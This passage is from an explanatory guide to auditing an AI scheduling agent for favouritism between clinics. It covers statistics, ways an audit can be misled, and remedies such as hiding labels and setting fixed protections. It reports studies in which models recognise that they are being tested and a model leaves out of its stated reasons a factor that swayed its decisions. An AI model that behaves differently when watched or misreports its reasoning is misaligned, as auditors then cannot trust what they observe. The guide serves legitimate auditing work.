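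The shares p₁ and p₂ are 0.6 and 0.5, and 7.85 comes from the two conventions. The result is 7.85 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01, or 385. A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so about 390 decisions per condition is a sensible target, or 1,950 for all five runs. Smaller differences need far more decisions, about 1,560 per condition to tell 55 per cent from 50. With only 390 per condition, the 4-point effect of the label in run 2 could easily be chance.

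The formula assumes that decisions are independent, but decisions that share a history are not. Chen therefore counts each society of agents as a single observation. If the auditor takes ten decisions from each history, and decisions within a history have a correlation of 0.2, the auditor needs 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as many decisions, or about 1,090 from 109 histories.

Failing to find a difference doesn't show that the agent is fair, because the audit may have been too small to detect one. To support a claim of no bias, the auditor needs an *equivalence test*. The clinics first agree on the largest difference they consider harmless, say 5 points either way. The auditor then calculates a 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference and claims equivalence only if the whole interval lies inside those limits.

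With 390 decisions per condition and an observed difference of 1 point, the interval runs from about −4.9 to +6.9, which rules out a bias of 10 points but not one of 5. If the agent has no bias, the auditor needs about 1,710 decisions per condition for an 80 per cent chance of showing that any difference is under 5 points. Chen used equivalence tests with limits of 1 point out of 10. An agent that gave insiders 5.4 points and outsiders 4.6 would fall within those limits, so an agent found "equivalent to zero" can still have a small preference.

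### What can mislead an auditor

The wording of a task can change the result. Chen ran the point-sharing task in four wordings, and the label effect in the free version varied by 3 to 5 points out of 10. Changing "group" to "team" alone pushed GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra to the maximum. An auditor should therefore use several wordings and report the range.

A model may also realise that it is being tested. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025, revised September 2026), a review by Jiaxu Zhou and colleagues, examined 576 simulations of AI societies. Six current models read the agents' instructions and correctly identified the experiment 65.2 per cent of the time. Older models did so 50.8 per cent of the time on a smaller set of studies. Recognition was especially common in games where players divide money. In every ultimatum or dictator game that the reviewers could assess, at least half of the models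 recognised the aim. Much of the evidence on favouritism in agents comes from similar games.

The review also found that 91 per cent of the studies broke at least one of its six principles for valid simulations, and that about half of the prompts imposed constraints that predetermined the outcome. When Zhou and colleagues repeated five well-known experiments with better controls, the reported group behaviour often vanished or reversed. Some of their principles matter less to this audit because they are meant for studies that use agents to learn about people, whereas the clinics only want to know how their own agent behaves. The clinics can make the test hard to recognise by writing it as ordinary booking requests, and then ask a fresh copy of the model what the requests are for.

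Flint Ashery and colleagues ran a game in which pairs of agents picked a letter and won points if they matched, and whole populations settled on one letter. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, showed the rules to 14 models. Most identified a coordination game and gave repeating the same letter as the best move after a match. Barrie and Törnberg argue that the agents may have been repeating published findings instead of developing a convention of their own, although a model can recognise an experiment without reciting its result.

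In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer that the models they questioned treated the game as having a single opponent. If every agent had stuck to its first successful letter, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the population would never have agreed. Small committed minorities could also overturn an established choice, which is hard to explain if the agents were following a remembered script.

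A better way to test this dispute is to use cases where recitation and the agent's own experience would lead to different choices. Chen's reversed histories provided such cases, and the agents' choices followed their experience. Asking a model what it recognises can't settle the dispute, because it may have learned a result without using it to choose.

Asking an agent about fairness can also change how it behaves. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) had groups of four agents decide how much of a 10-point endowment to put into a shared pot. In some versions, each agent also reported privately after every round what others typically gave and what would be acceptable, and later prompts reminded it of its answers. This alone raised contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 points on all four models. An auditor who keeps asking the scheduling agent what would be fair may therefore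 make it fairer while the audit lasts. Asking a separate copy of the agent is safer.

Muralidharan and colleagues wanted those reports because imitation, strategy and a shared norm can all produce the same behaviour. An agent's explanations of its decisions are a poor substitute. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) used matched cases to look for preferences that seven models did not mention when they decided on job applicants, loans and university places. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the application linked the applicant to a minority religion, but it cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the decisions that changed. In one pair, it treated the same level of debt as a serious obstacle for one application and as acceptable for the other.

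In Arcuschin and colleagues' method, a language model reads 30 sample cases, suggests factors that might matter, and writes versions of each case with and without each factor. This could help clinic A find details that stand in for a patient's clinic, such as home language or the style of a referral letter. Testing more factors produces more false alarms, so the auditor needs a stricter standard of proof. With 20 factors, a simple correction lowers the usual 5 per cent significance threshold to 0.25 per cent. A third of the biases they reported still had 95 per cent confidence intervals that included zero, so the auditor should retest any new finding on fresh cases.

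### Choosing a remedy

The right remedy depends on what causes the favouritism. In the invented results above, the agent learned it from the booking history, so giving the agent a new instruction might help less than giving it a better history. The table compares six options.

| Remedy | What it changes | Evidence so far | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide which clinic each patient belongs to | The cue | Tested on current models | Names and other details can give the clinic away |
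| Start with an even-handed record | The behaviour the agent copies | Tested on current models | The record can become partisan again |
| Curate training data | What the model learns | Tested on the writing of small, older models | Only someone who can train the model can do it |
| Ask for the other side's view | The agent's viewpoint | Tested on opinions and stereotypes, with mixed results | It can reverse the bias |
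| Set fixed protections for outsiders | What the agent may do | Instructions tested on related tasks; hard limits proposed | They cover only the situations someone foresaw |
| Give outsiders their own agent | Who argues for them | Proposed, on the model of legal advocates | A weak agent may lose a good case |

### Changing what the agent sees

Hiding labels is easy and works well when nothing else identifies the group. Del Giudice and colleagues found that their teams of agents split into factions only when labels were visible. The researchers suggest telling each agent only what the others can do, while the program that coordinates the agents keeps their identities for audits. Clinic A's booking system could likewise remove the names of the clinic and doctor from each request and store them in a separate log.

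Some of the hidden information may be useful. A frail patient's clinic might suggest how far she has to travel, for example, but the system could give the agent the distance instead. Adding relevant facts may also reduce favouritism. When Chen printed each agent's wealth beside its name, GPT-4.1 mini's preference for its own group was 4.0 points, compared with 6.7 when wealth was hidden. Showing each patient's expected medical benefit might similarly draw attention away from the clinic.

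A clinic that can't hide the labels could tell the agent to ignore them. *Truth or Tribe* compared three prompts on GPT-4o. Telling the agent to judge arguments only on their logic reduced favouritism more than asking it to work through the opposing arguments or adding two imaginary advisers, "The Logician" and "The Skeptic". But the agent still sees the labels, so the clinic must rely on it to follow the instruction.

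An even-handed record removed most of the favouritism in Chen's experiments, and it addresses the cause if the agent is copying its colleagues. The clinics could create a genuine one by letting a neutral rule assign the slots for the first few weeks. They would also need to check the record for misconduct that went unchallenged. When a member of Chen's groups cheated, agents could give up a point to disavow the cheat. The share that did so fell by 56 to 81 percentage points on GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and o3 if the rest of the group excused the cheating. An agent that sees clinic A's manager excuse exaggerated claims of urgency might likewise learn to overlook them.

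### Changing how the agent thinks

Developers can act earlier, during training. Hu and colleagues did so by filtering biased sentences out of partisan posts. *Debias It Yourself* (2026) instead adds training examples, which are pairs of biased and corrected answers based on five techniques that psychologists use to reduce prejudice. One technique is to focus on the individual instead of the group, and another is to take the viewpoint of the person facing the stereotype. These techniques target stereotypes, so they might stop an agent from assuming that clinic B's doctors exaggerate. They are less likely to help if the agent judges everyone accurately and still puts clinic A first.

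A prompt can also ask a model to take another viewpoint. In an early test, Dong, Zhunis and colleagues (*Persona Setting Pitfall*, 2024) asked GPT-4o to rate its agreement with six Republican and six Democratic statements from −3 to +3. They then told it that it was a Republican and asked again.

| Prompt | Republican statements | Democratic statements | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No identity | −1.53 | +2.43 | 3.96 towards the Democratic side |
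| "You are a Republican…" | +0.90 | −0.54 | 1.44 towards the Republican side |

The gap shrank, which Dong and colleagues describe as reducing the bias, but it also changed direction, because the new identity made GPT-4o cooler towards Democratic statements as well as warmer towards Republican ones. Simply telling the model not to discriminate by political stance left a gap of 3.00. Assigning an identity worked better on statements hostile to men or to women, where telling GPT-4o that it was a man cut the gap from 1.52 to 0.28 without reversing it.

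Considering clinic B's position is different from joining clinic B, because the scheduling agent may simply favour clinic B's patients if it believes it works there. In a later paper, *Multi-Persona Thinking for Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026), Chen, Luo and colleagues try to avoid this by having a model reason from contrasting identities and a neutral position, then revise its answer over several rounds. They report less bias than earlier prompting methods on two standard tests, but the extra reasoning makes each decision slower and more expensive.

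Prompts of this kind work better on some models than others. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) measured bias between speakers of standard American English and African American English. Giving the model a role to play cut the gap on Claude Haiku from 2.03 to 0.67 on a ten-point scale, but widened it on Llama 3.2 from 1.19 to 1.47. Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2025) also caution in *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups* that it is unclear what taking someone's perspective means for a language model. A clinic that tries such a prompt should then repeat the audit and check for bias in both directions.

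### Protecting outsiders from a partial agent

Other remedies limit the harm an agent can do even if it remains partial. For example, the booking software could block clinic A's agent from cancelling a clinic B booking without clinic B's consent. This limit works whatever the agent's motives and whether or not it recognises a test. Written instructions are weaker because they work only if the agent follows them, but they can still have large effects, as they did on the AI travel agents and on Claude's sharing of computing capacity.

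Fixed protections can also help emergency patients, who would still be outsiders if the two clinics shared an identity. Suppose the clinics reserve one slot each day for emergencies, and an emergency patient needs it three days out of five. The slot goes unused on the other two days unless the software releases it to the clinics at noon. Releasing it reduces waste, but an emergency patient who arrives at one o'clock may find it taken.

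An agent that represents outsiders adapts better to unforeseen situations, but it costs more, and it must be able to argue its case as well as clinic A's agent does. Emergency patients can't hire one in advance, so the hospital or a public body would have to pay for it. The auditor should then test all the agents together, because two agents that each pass alone may still trade slots in a way that leaves the emergency patient worse off.
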